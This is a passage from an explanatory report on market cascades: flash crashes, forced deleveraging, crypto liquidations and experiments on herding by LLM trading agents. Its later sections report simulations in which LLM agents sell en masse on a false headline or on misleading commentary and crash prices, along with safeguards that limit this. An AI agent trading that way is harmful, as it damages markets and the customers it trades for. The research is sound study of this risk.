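| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
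| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to about $58 million, and CME's system pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most stocks are back near their earlier prices |

The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Investors use volume rules like this to avoid disturbing a market, because the rules slow selling when few people are trading. The company using the program had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts with a method that also accounted for price and time. On May 6, the program finished in about 20 minutes.

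The volume rule failed because volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They bought some of the program's contracts, reached the limit of what they were willing to hold, and began selling to one another. Every 1,000 contracts they traded raised the program's allowance for the next minute by 90. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the program responded to the higher volume by sending more sell orders.

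In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transaction records for the E-Mini on May 6 and the three previous days. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These firms usually held small positions for short periods, which is harmless when there are plenty of other buyers. On May 6, their trading added a great deal of volume but absorbed little of the selling.

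The fall spread to individual stocks through arbitrage. Some firms bought E-Minis, which had become cheap, and sold the matching stocks or funds that tracked the index. As prices moved further than their programs allowed, many trading firms paused their systems, and market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrew. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids as low as one cent, which market makers had posted because they were required to always quote a price. Exchanges and regulators later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier values. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

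CME's five-second pause interrupted the trading among fast firms and gave other buyers time to send orders. The selling program continued. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports regulators' preliminary finding that one firm only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. The price therefore recovered during the program's last six minutes of selling, once buyers had returned.

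### The dispute over the large seller

CME defended the fund company's orders as legitimate hedging. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-Minis traded that day and less than 9% of those traded while the program was running. Neither figure shows that the program was harmless. It was set to sell about 9% of the volume, so its share would have been close to 9% however much damage it did, and much of the volume came from contracts that changed hands repeatedly.

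It is more informative to leave out the firms that buy and sell within the day. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the remaining sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, including 35,000 from the program, and the remaining buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program, sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than purchases. (Some of the buyers came in only because the price was falling, so this doesn't prove that the price would have held.)

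Others put more weight on the state of the market. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and that liquidity was already drying up by mid-afternoon. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts in the industry about the official account, including about the importance of contracts passing among fast traders. These explanations are compatible. The program supplied much of the initial selling, and each sale had an unusually large effect because offers to buy had already fallen by more than half.

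A second suspect emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of canceling them before they trade. Sarao's program kept large sell orders slightly above the best price and moved them whenever the price moved, so other traders saw heavy selling that was never meant to happen. On May 6, these orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million, at least a fifth of all visible sell orders.

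Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but the plea doesn't show that the fake orders caused the crash. The program stopped at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and Sarao had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed. The orders may still have discouraged buying earlier in the afternoon, when buyers were already scarce.

The outside shock was the news from Europe and the fund company's decision to hedge, and fixed rules about volume and holdings turned it into a crash. Neither the fund company's program nor Sarao's needed to learn anything to have the effects it did.

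### August 2007 and the funds with the same stocks

Forced selling can also spread between funds that own the same stocks, even if they have no dealings with one another. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful US hedge funds reported record losses. There was little warning in the broader stock market, where the S&P 500 rose on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied the funds that suffered most. These funds used statistical models to pick stocks and were market-neutral, meaning they bought stocks they expected to do well and sold short an equal amount of stocks they expected to do badly. To sell a stock short, a fund borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, so it gains if the price falls. A market-neutral fund should earn about the same whether the market rises or falls.

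Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money and borrows to hold $400 million of one group of stocks and short $400 million of another. A second fund with the same positions has to close them, so it sells the first group and buys back the second. If this lowers the first group's prices by 1% and raises the second group's by 1%, the first fund loses $8 million, or 8% of its investors' money. That loss may breach a limit set by its lenders or its own managers. If it does, the first fund has to close its positions too, which causes losses at a third fund with the same positions.

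Khandani and Lo proposed that the August losses began this way, with the rapid closing of one or more large portfolios. The speed and price impact of the selling suggested that it was forced, perhaps because a lender had demanded more margin or a firm had decided to reduce its risk. The selling then put pressure on other portfolios, whose loss limits and borrowing rules caused further losses on Thursday, August 9.

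The two researchers tested the idea by simulating a simple strategy that buys stocks that have recently done badly and sells short those that have done well. Without borrowing, the strategy lost about 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained almost 6% on Friday. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple its daily gains and losses would have lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. If its rules had then forced it to sell, it would also have missed the rebound. The rebound is the best evidence that forced trading had distorted prices, because bad news about the companies would not have disappeared overnight.

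In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to estimate when the selling took place. They found signs of a small wave of selling on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m. From August 8, firms temporarily withdrew money from market making. The simulated strategy's two worst days were August 8 and 9, after the longer wave had ended, as one would expect if the loss of liquidity had raised g.

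This remains a hypothesis about who sold and why, because Khandani and Lo worked from simulations, fund returns and trading records rather than the funds' own accounts of their positions. The outside shock was probably trouble in another market, such as the losses on US mortgage debt that summer, which left some firms short of cash. Margin and loss limits spread the damage from fund to fund. The explanation doesn't require that the programs learn, only that the funds' models, built from much the same data, had chosen similar stocks.

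### The crypto crash of October 10, 2025

Crypto exchanges apply their margin rules automatically and at all hours. Most crypto derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, which follow the price of a coin such as Bitcoin but never expire (*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, 2026). Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. Traders put up a deposit, called margin, instead of paying the full price, so $100 might support a $1,000 position.

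A 10% fall would use up that $100. The exchange therefore runs a liquidation engine, a program that monitors each account and closes the position before its margin is gone, for instance after a 9% fall. The engine sells at whatever price it can get, and its sales may push other accounts past their limits. It usually doesn't give customers time to add money, though a stockbroker may.

On October 10, 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced tariffs of 100% on Chinese imports. Within a few hours, exchanges had force-closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). That was roughly ten times as much as in any earlier episode. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high and that many smaller coins fell much further. *Where does the criticality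 live?* attributes the first few percent of the fall to the tariff news and the rest to the exchanges' own rules.

One of those rules set the value of collateral. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, let customers use a token called USDe as margin and valued it partly by its price on Binance itself. USDe is supposed to stay close to $1, but during the crash it traded at about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to $1 on other exchanges. A customer who had posted $100 of USDe then had only about $65 of margin, so Binance's liquidation engine could close a position that the same collateral would have protected elsewhere.

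Binance later compensated affected customers and changed its pricing method. It said USDe's sharpest fall came after the wider market had reached its lowest point. If so, the old pricing method added to customers' losses but could not have started the crash. Binance has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing is easy to check against price records.

### Closing the winners' positions

When the price of a perpetual future falls, some traders gain what others lose, so the exchange can pay the winners only if it can collect from the losers. Suppose a trader has $100 of margin behind a $1,000 bet that a coin will rise, and the price falls 15% before the liquidation engine can sell. The trader has lost $150, but the exchange can collect only the $100 of margin.

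The exchange's insurance fund normally covers the missing $50. If that fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes a winning position at a price the loser can afford. A trader who had made the opposite $1,000 bet would have been up $150, but now receives $100 and no longer has a position. Exchanges need a rule like this because they often can't pursue a customer for a debt. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), exchanges that handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures use a ranking model developed by the exchange BitMEX to choose whose positions to close. The model puts the most profitable and most heavily leveraged positions first.

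Exchanges use auto-deleveraging as a last resort, and they used it more on October 10 and 11 than ever before. Several invoked it at the same time because liquidations had exhausted their insurance funds. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its transactions, closed $2.05 billion of positions this way across 75 coins. The closures were concentrated in the five minutes after 21:16 UTC.

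Auto-deleveraging can weaken a cascade or make it worse. It matches a loser directly with a winner, so the exchange doesn't have to sell the loser's position into a falling market, and g goes down. But many apparent winners are hedging rather than betting on a fall. A market maker may own $1,000 of a coin and hold a matching bet against it so that price changes cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the market maker is exposed to the full fall in the coin's price. It may sell the coin, and it has good reason to stop making offers until it knows which of its other positions are safe.

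Traders may also avoid an exchange afterward. *Autodeleveraging* notes that Hyperliquid seemed to have lost nearly half of its open interest, the total value of customers' positions, while Binance and a smaller rival recovered to earlier levels. Since both Binance and Hyperliquid had closed winning positions, auto-deleveraging alone can't explain the difference.

### Counting the liquidations

Estimates of the October 2025 liquidations range from about $10 billion to about $19 billion, largely because data firms cover different exchanges and periods. Anyone can count every liquidation on Hyperliquid, but Binance's public data feed reports at most one per second for each contract. A total built from that feed will miss many liquidations during a fast crash, so even the higher estimate may be too low.

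Both figures also measure the full size of the closed positions, including the part that traders had not paid for, so they are a better guide to how much selling the rules forced than to how much traders lost. If the average position was ten times its margin, $19 billion of liquidations would have used up about $1.9 billion of the traders' own money.

*Where does the criticality live?* found no warning signal that worked consistently across seven crypto cascades. Before the October 2025 cascade, the largest, measures of borrowing and order flow became more strongly correlated with their own recent values, which can be a sign that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Prices showed no such change. Before the August 2024 crash, the pattern was reversed. A monitoring system designed around the October 2025 cascade could therefore have tracked the wrong data in August 2024.

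Fixed liquidation and auto-deleveraging rules are enough to explain how the tariff shock spread. Many crypto traders use automated programs, some of which may learn, but none of these studies attributes the cascade to learning agents.

### The technology sell-off of autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, the companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index lost $2.3 trillion in market value. It was the worst day for technology stocks since 2020 (Ehsan, *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*, 2026). AFP's *Tech firms suffer bloodbath as US midterms fuel AI fears* (2026) linked the selling to uncertainty about the AI industry after the US elections.

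Volatility-targeting funds added to the selling that autumn because wider price swings required them to reduce their holdings. They sold about $400 billion of stocks between mid-October and November 25, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. The Nasdaq-100 was moving by 3% to 6% on some days. Goldman Sachs expected trend-following funds to sell another $68 billion over the next five trading days.

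The $400 billion covers about six weeks, so it doesn't show how much these funds sold on November 5 or how far they moved prices. They were also reacting to swings that other investors had helped cause. The role of leveraged ETFs is less clear. In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned the G20 that these ETFs could worsen sell-offs, according to International Business Times UK's *Andrew Bailey Warns G20 That Retail Investors Buying Leveraged ETFs Could Worsen* (2026). The mechanism is plausible, but his warning isn't evidence of what the ETFs did two months later.

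Hedge funds that pick individual stocks also closed out trades in October faster than they had in over ten years, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in International Business Times' *Hedge Funds Slashed Jobs and Dumped Trades After Market's Thursday Rout* (2026). This resembles August 2007, although managers may also cut positions by choice.

Retail investors often buy when prices drop, but on November 5 they sold more than they bought. International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026) reported that they had sold a net $338 million of individual stocks with less than an hour of trading left. They bought more than $100 million in the last ten minutes and ended the day with net sales of $151 million. These amounts are tiny beside a $2.3 trillion fall, so the lack of retail buying probably mattered less than the caution of larger buyers.

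The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, concluded that existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves that autumn, but that little stress had spread between markets. Its clearest example of amplification involved French government bonds, not stocks, and came from hedge funds cutting their borrowing.

None of these reports attributes the November fall to AI agents. Retail investors' agents also managed too little money to have caused it. Even if every agentic account at Robinhood had sold everything on November 5, the sales would have totaled roughly $250 million, less than a thousandth of what volatility-targeting funds sold over the six weeks.

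## How similar models make the same move at once

Margin limits and stop-loss orders make investors sell together when a price crosses a set level. LLM agents can sell together without such rules or any messages between them, if they draw the same conclusion from the same information. Herding, in the broad sense, means many agents take the same side of a market at the same time, whether they imitate one another or reason alike. In some experiments LLM agents herd enough to crash a simulated market, and in others they herd less than people do.

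### Why separate agents choose the same trade

Many agents share a model and a news feed. Copies of a model can still make different choices, because LLMs generate text partly at random, but some models vary much less than others. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that replayed the same market situations three times and required the model to pick a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in roughly 90% to 95%. Customers who all used Fable 5 would therefore end up in the same trade far more often than customers who all used one of the Qwen models.

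Models from different companies can also give the same answer. Their developers train them on overlapping text, so they may learn to respond to the same features of a situation. Developers also tune their models toward answers that people prefer, which may make the answers more alike. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on trading agents.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Barton and colleagues also studied agents whose software displayed only nine of the roughly 100 crypto contracts they could trade: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded. Those nine attracted 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% expected from random choice. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer, the last one displayed, 1.75 times as often as the fourth. The two contracts differed little in other ways, so the display itself was steering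 the agents, and the decision to show three gainers acted as a coordination rule, probably an unintended one.

### Errors that don't cancel out

When many traders act independently, their errors largely cancel out, because one trader's excessive buying offsets another's excessive selling. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* how similarity among agents weakens this effect. They split each agent's order into a corrective part and a non-corrective part. If an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying that responds to the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to the tone of the news.

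Across N agents, the average non-corrective order has a variance of

Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's non-corrective orders, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. As more agents join, the first term shrinks but the second term, the correlation floor, stays the same.

Suppose σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.3. With 10 agents, the variance is 0.07 + 0.3, or 0.37. With 1,000 agents, it is still 0.301. For independent agents, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.001. A thousand correlated agents therefore cancel one another's errors about as well as three or four independent ones. Their typical combined error is about 17 times that of a thousand independent agents.

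Using several models lowers only the part of the floor that the models cause. Suppose habits shared within a model family account for 0.2 of the variance, news that every agent reads accounts for 0.1, and individual randomness accounts for 0.7. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.3, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.1. Dividing a large population equally among four families halves the floor, from 0.3 to 0.15. Adding more families can't lower it below 0.1, because every agent still reads the same news.

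### Three tests with LLM traders

To test whether current models share such errors, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable two models were on general tests unrelated to finance, the more alike their remaining orders were. Averaging over any number of such models would not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021.

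Whether two models came from the same company had no clear effect. Mixing suppliers may therefore help less than in the four-family example, which assumes that the families' habits are unrelated.

This evidence is thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of the pairs. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removed some of the randomness that would make individual orders differ. And an order counts as non-corrective even if it is a sensible response to an analyst's view, so the correlation measures similarity rather than shared mistakes.

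*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found a similar pattern among LLM agents in a minority game, where players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In mixed groups, the choices of the most advanced models had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while those of weaker models had almost none. Groups of only advanced models lost 0.40 points per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for groups of weaker models. However, the advanced models herded somewhat less when they played only one another.

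Similar behavior can also improve a market. In their second test, Ross and colleagues simulated trading in one asset, whose value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. They mixed noise traders with LLM traders that all used the same model and received an estimate of the asset's value. The more LLM traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the value. With only LLM traders, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini scored lowest on general tests but kept the price most accurate, because it placed the largest orders when the price was away from the value.

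In the third test, every trader also received eight comments per round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. An agent that believed this when the asset was worth $120 would sell at any price above about $90. The average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large with only LLM traders as with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet under the misleading ones.

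However, the commentary was extreme. It was unanimous, continued in every round, and told the agents how to trade, so part of the damage came from agents following instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each setting only five times in the second test and three times in the third. They also didn't vary the total number of traders, so they haven't yet confirmed in a market that the floor persists as that number grows.

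### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena measured how many agents must react the same way to cause a crash. They gave three LLMs 300 shares each and a false, unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When a model sold, it sold all or nearly all of its shares.

Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

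The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with up to 800 agents that bought and sold as often as the models had. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, while value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. With no agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It lowered the price by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% of runs with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results, and the price fell by almost 10% with 400 agents of any of the three.

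The speed of the selling mattered more than the amount. An outside seller that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The 400 agents together owned the same number of shares but sold most of them within about four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy.

A model that ignores prices can start a crash but can't deepen one. The 2010-sized crash described earlier began with a larger outside sale, and DeepSeek agents nearly doubled it. Adding 400 Gemini agents deepened it only from 9.2% to 10.8%, and adding 400 Luna agents made no difference.

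Wang and Saxena repeated these runs with different safeguards. The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

| Setting | False headline | Small outside sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
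| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause copied the US rule for large stocks. The price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause did not begin in any of the 300 headline runs because the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

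The freeze and the loss limit work outside the model, so neither has to wait for an LLM to reason. The freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually steep one-minute fall. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Together they prevented the headline crash and removed the agents' contribution to the other two falls. The drawback of the freeze is that it also halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

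The loss limit worked because it stopped agents from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with one that sold the agent's shares at a 3% loss, forced sales triggered more forced sales, and 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

Variety among the agents helped less than these controls. With the three models mixed equally, the headline still crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, although the 2010-sized crash deepened only to 12.8%. Varying the timing helped more. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600.

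Each simulated agent also held $30,000 of a single stock, whereas Robinhood's agentic accounts hold roughly $1,700 each. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run, and Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the number of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of one stock, nearly a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts in October, so such a crash is unlikely for now.

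### Agents that herd less than professionals

In February 2025, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Seven months later, Fed economists Hansen and Lee reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) that LLM agents herded less than human traders. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100.

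Each trader received a private clue about the asset's value, which was right 70% of the time. Traders took turns and could see the earlier trades, and a market maker adjusted the price after each one. Hansen and Lee counted a trader as herding if it followed the majority of earlier trades regardless of its own clue. This definition is narrower than the broad one because it covers only imitation. They replaced the professionals with agents running on four models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

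| | Professionals | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Herding never pays** | | |
| Bought on a good clue and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% |
| **Herding sometimes pays** | | |
| Bought on a good clue and sold on a bad one | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% |

In the second version, the market maker doesn't know whether there has been any news, so it adjusts the price cautiously. Earlier trades then contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, so copying them can be profitable. Copying would have been the best choice in 37% of the LLM agents' decisions, but they never did it.

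The agents' written reasoning shows that they avoided herding partly because they overlooked what other traders' decisions revealed. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good clue and 30 after a bad one, so it chose to buy after a good clue and sell after a bad one. Accounting for the earlier trades would have raised those values to 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

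In a 2026 update, Hansen and Lee report that agents changed their behavior when their instructions explained when herding is profitable. These agents ignored their own clue in 59% of decisions and followed the crowd in 47%. Their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0, so a trading firm would have an obvious reason to write such instructions.

Agents that imitate each other less can also act more alike. In the version where herding can be profitable, three of the four models acted on their clue in every decision, while professionals did so in only about half of theirs. If all the copies of one of these three models received the same clue, they would all make the same trade. Hansen and Lee gave agents separate clues, so agents that followed them often traded in opposite directions. The two researchers state that they did not study what happens when many traders rely on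 one model.

The models also associated green with good news and red with bad, as people do, which could affect many copies at once. With those colors, the agents followed their clue in 99% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colors, the agents followed it in 51% of decisions and did the opposite in a quarter.

### Which simulated markets form bubbles

Experiments on bubbles also disagree. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLM traders usually kept prices near an asset's value and seldom produced the booms and busts common with human subjects. The agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate the asset's value. They also finished with more similar portfolios than people did, which shows that accurate prices and similar behavior can occur together.

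*Machine Spirits* (2026) found that some models priced assets at their value, while others formed bubbles. The bubbles came mainly from models of middling capability that predicted recent price trends would continue strongly. Bubbles also appeared in TwinMarket, a simulation discussed in the survey by Ren and colleagues, where LLM investors interact on a social network and can spread enthusiasm to one another.

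The type of AI also affects how closely agents coordinate. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. LLM investors held more varied beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict.

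Small changes in wording can alter any of these results. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM investors trade less when their instructions describe them as more cautious. In five of six cases, at least one step toward greater caution increased the average order. One group's orders grew from 0.26% to 2.10% of its wealth. The researchers used a small model (8 billion parameters), so larger models may follow such descriptions better. Still, a firm that gives its agents different personalities can't assume that their trading will differ as intended.

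### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the agents know. The Fed's agents had private clues that often conflicted, while Wang and Saxena's agents read one headline that gave nearly all of them a reason to sell. Wang and Saxena's own results show how much this matters. When the headline reached only half of the agents, a population of 200 went from crashing the market in 93% of runs to never crashing it. (A population of 400 still crashed it every time.)

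Whether agents have a trustworthy estimate of value also matters. Agents that have one tend to buy when the price is too low, so their agreement keeps the price accurate. Wang and Saxena's agents had no such estimate, and in Ross and colleagues' third test the commentary discredited the one the agents had. The same readiness to act on information then pushed the price the wrong way.

The experiments also differed in how much agents could move the price. In the Fed's experiment, each agent traded one unit when its turn came, and the market maker had time to adjust. Wang and Saxena let hundreds of agents sell whole positions within minutes, in a market that became less liquid as prices moved. Their design is better for testing whether similar decisions can cause a crash, while the Fed's is better for testing whether agents copy one another.

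All of these are simulations whose rules the researchers chose. Xia and colleagues advise treating simulated markets mainly as a source of hypotheses. They describe a plausible but not established risk that similar training makes trading strategies more alike.

### Agents trading at live prices

Two recent studies come closer to real markets. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 LLM agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade at live US prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents used four models and worked in groups of ten. One group per model was isolated, and agents in the other groups could read their groupmates' messages or notes.

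The isolated groups show that agents can make the same trades without communicating. All ten isolated agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, five of them at the same price in the same second. Five of the ten isolated DeepSeek agents also bought the stock, but only two of the ten Grok agents did. Five isolated agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol sold shares in the memory maker Micron within 21 minutes of one another, each citing its own test.

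In the isolated groups, 14% to 53% of sales came within 30 minutes of a groupmate's sale of the same stock, compared with 40% to 91% in the groups that could communicate. Some of the similarity therefore arose without communication, but shared models don't explain all of it, because the agents also had the same instructions, similar morning schedules and research assistants running on the same models. Pretend orders don't move prices, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agents would have caused a crash.

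Barton and colleagues recorded AI agents trading real money in 3,505 customer accounts for 21 days in early 2026. The agents all ran on the same Qwen3 model and traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes). In one case, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour on March 1. The researchers counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means that they hold the same coins.

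Some of this would have happened without herding. The accounts made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly eight per coin every ten minutes, so ten sales in a busy ten minutes aren't remarkable. The organizers also occasionally eliminated the weakest coin, and having fewer coins to choose from would by itself have increased the overlap. The rush on March 1 is harder to explain as coincidence, but Barton and colleagues had no comparison group to separate imitation from reactions to the same information.

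No study has yet isolated both the cause of herding among live agents and its effect on prices. Fayaz and colleagues had a comparison group, but their study involved no real orders. Barton and colleagues studied real orders without a comparison group. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that applied economists' standard measures of herding to agents trading live.

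## How ordering rules amplify demand swings

A change in customer demand travels through a supply chain one firm at a time, unlike a false headline, which reaches every trading agent at once. Each firm adjusts its own orders based on the orders it receives, and its supplier then reacts to those adjusted orders, which is how the bullwhip effect builds up.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how Procter & Gamble executives were surprised by how much distributors' orders for Pampers varied, since sales in shops fluctuated only moderately. Researchers measure this effect with the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A ratio of 1 means the firm's orders vary as much as demand does. Variance is in squared units, so a ratio of 4 means the firm's order swings are typically twice as large as the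 swings in demand.

Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, found the same pattern in whole industries. Since 1950, monthly growth in US materials output has varied about one and a half times as much as growth in consumer goods output. Oil and gas drilling has fluctuated about three times as much as oil and gas production.

### One rise in demand, four firms

In the standard Beer Game, customers buy four cases of beer a week at first, then eight a week until the end. Nobody warns the players about the change. Each week, players pay $0.50 for every case they have in stock and $1.00 for every case they owe but can't deliver.

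Suppose all four firms follow the same sensible rule. Each expects to sell the average of its last five weeks' sales, and each keeps enough beer, in stock and on order, to cover two weeks of expected sales. In the first week of higher demand, the retailer's average rises from 4 to 4.8 cases, so its target rises from 8 to 9.6. It orders the 8 cases it has just sold plus 1.6 to reach the new target, for a total of 9.6. The orders the wholesaler receives therefore jump from 4 to 9.6, so it raises its own target and orders 11.8. The table shows how orders grow up the chain, assuming for simplicity that they reach the next firm immediately.

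| Cases per week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weeks 1–5 | 8 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
| Weeks 6–10 | 8 | 8 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Weeks 11–15 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 16–20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |

After customers change their behavior once, the factory brews almost five times its old output for five weeks, nearly shuts down, then overshoots again. No firm in this example panics, miscounts or breaks the rule. The distributor cuts its orders in week 6 because the wholesaler has finished building up its stock and now orders less, which looks to the distributor like a fall in demand.

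### Four causes

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* identifies four causes. The first is forecasting, as in the example above, where every firm treats a rise in orders as a sign of higher sales to come. The second is batching. A shop that sells 10 cases every week but orders 40 every fourth week, perhaps to save on trucks, turns steady demand into orders of 40, 0, 0 and 0. The third is price changes, which lead buyers to stock up during a discount and order little afterward. The fourth is rationing, when firms that expect a shortage order more than they need in the hope of getting a larger share.

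The Beer Game leaves out three of these causes. Prices never change, a large order is no cheaper per case than a small one, and each supplier has only one customer, so nobody competes for scarce beer. Any amplification in the game must come from how the players forecast demand and manage their stock.

### How much a correct rule amplifies

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out the least amplification that the rule in the example can produce. If a firm forecasts with the average of the last p weeks, and demand varies independently from week to week, then

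bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

L is the delivery time plus one, as one of the researchers explains in lecture notes (Simchi-Levi, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*). An order placed at the end of week 1 arrives at the start of week 1 + L. If L = 2, it arrives at the start of week 3, after one full week in transit.

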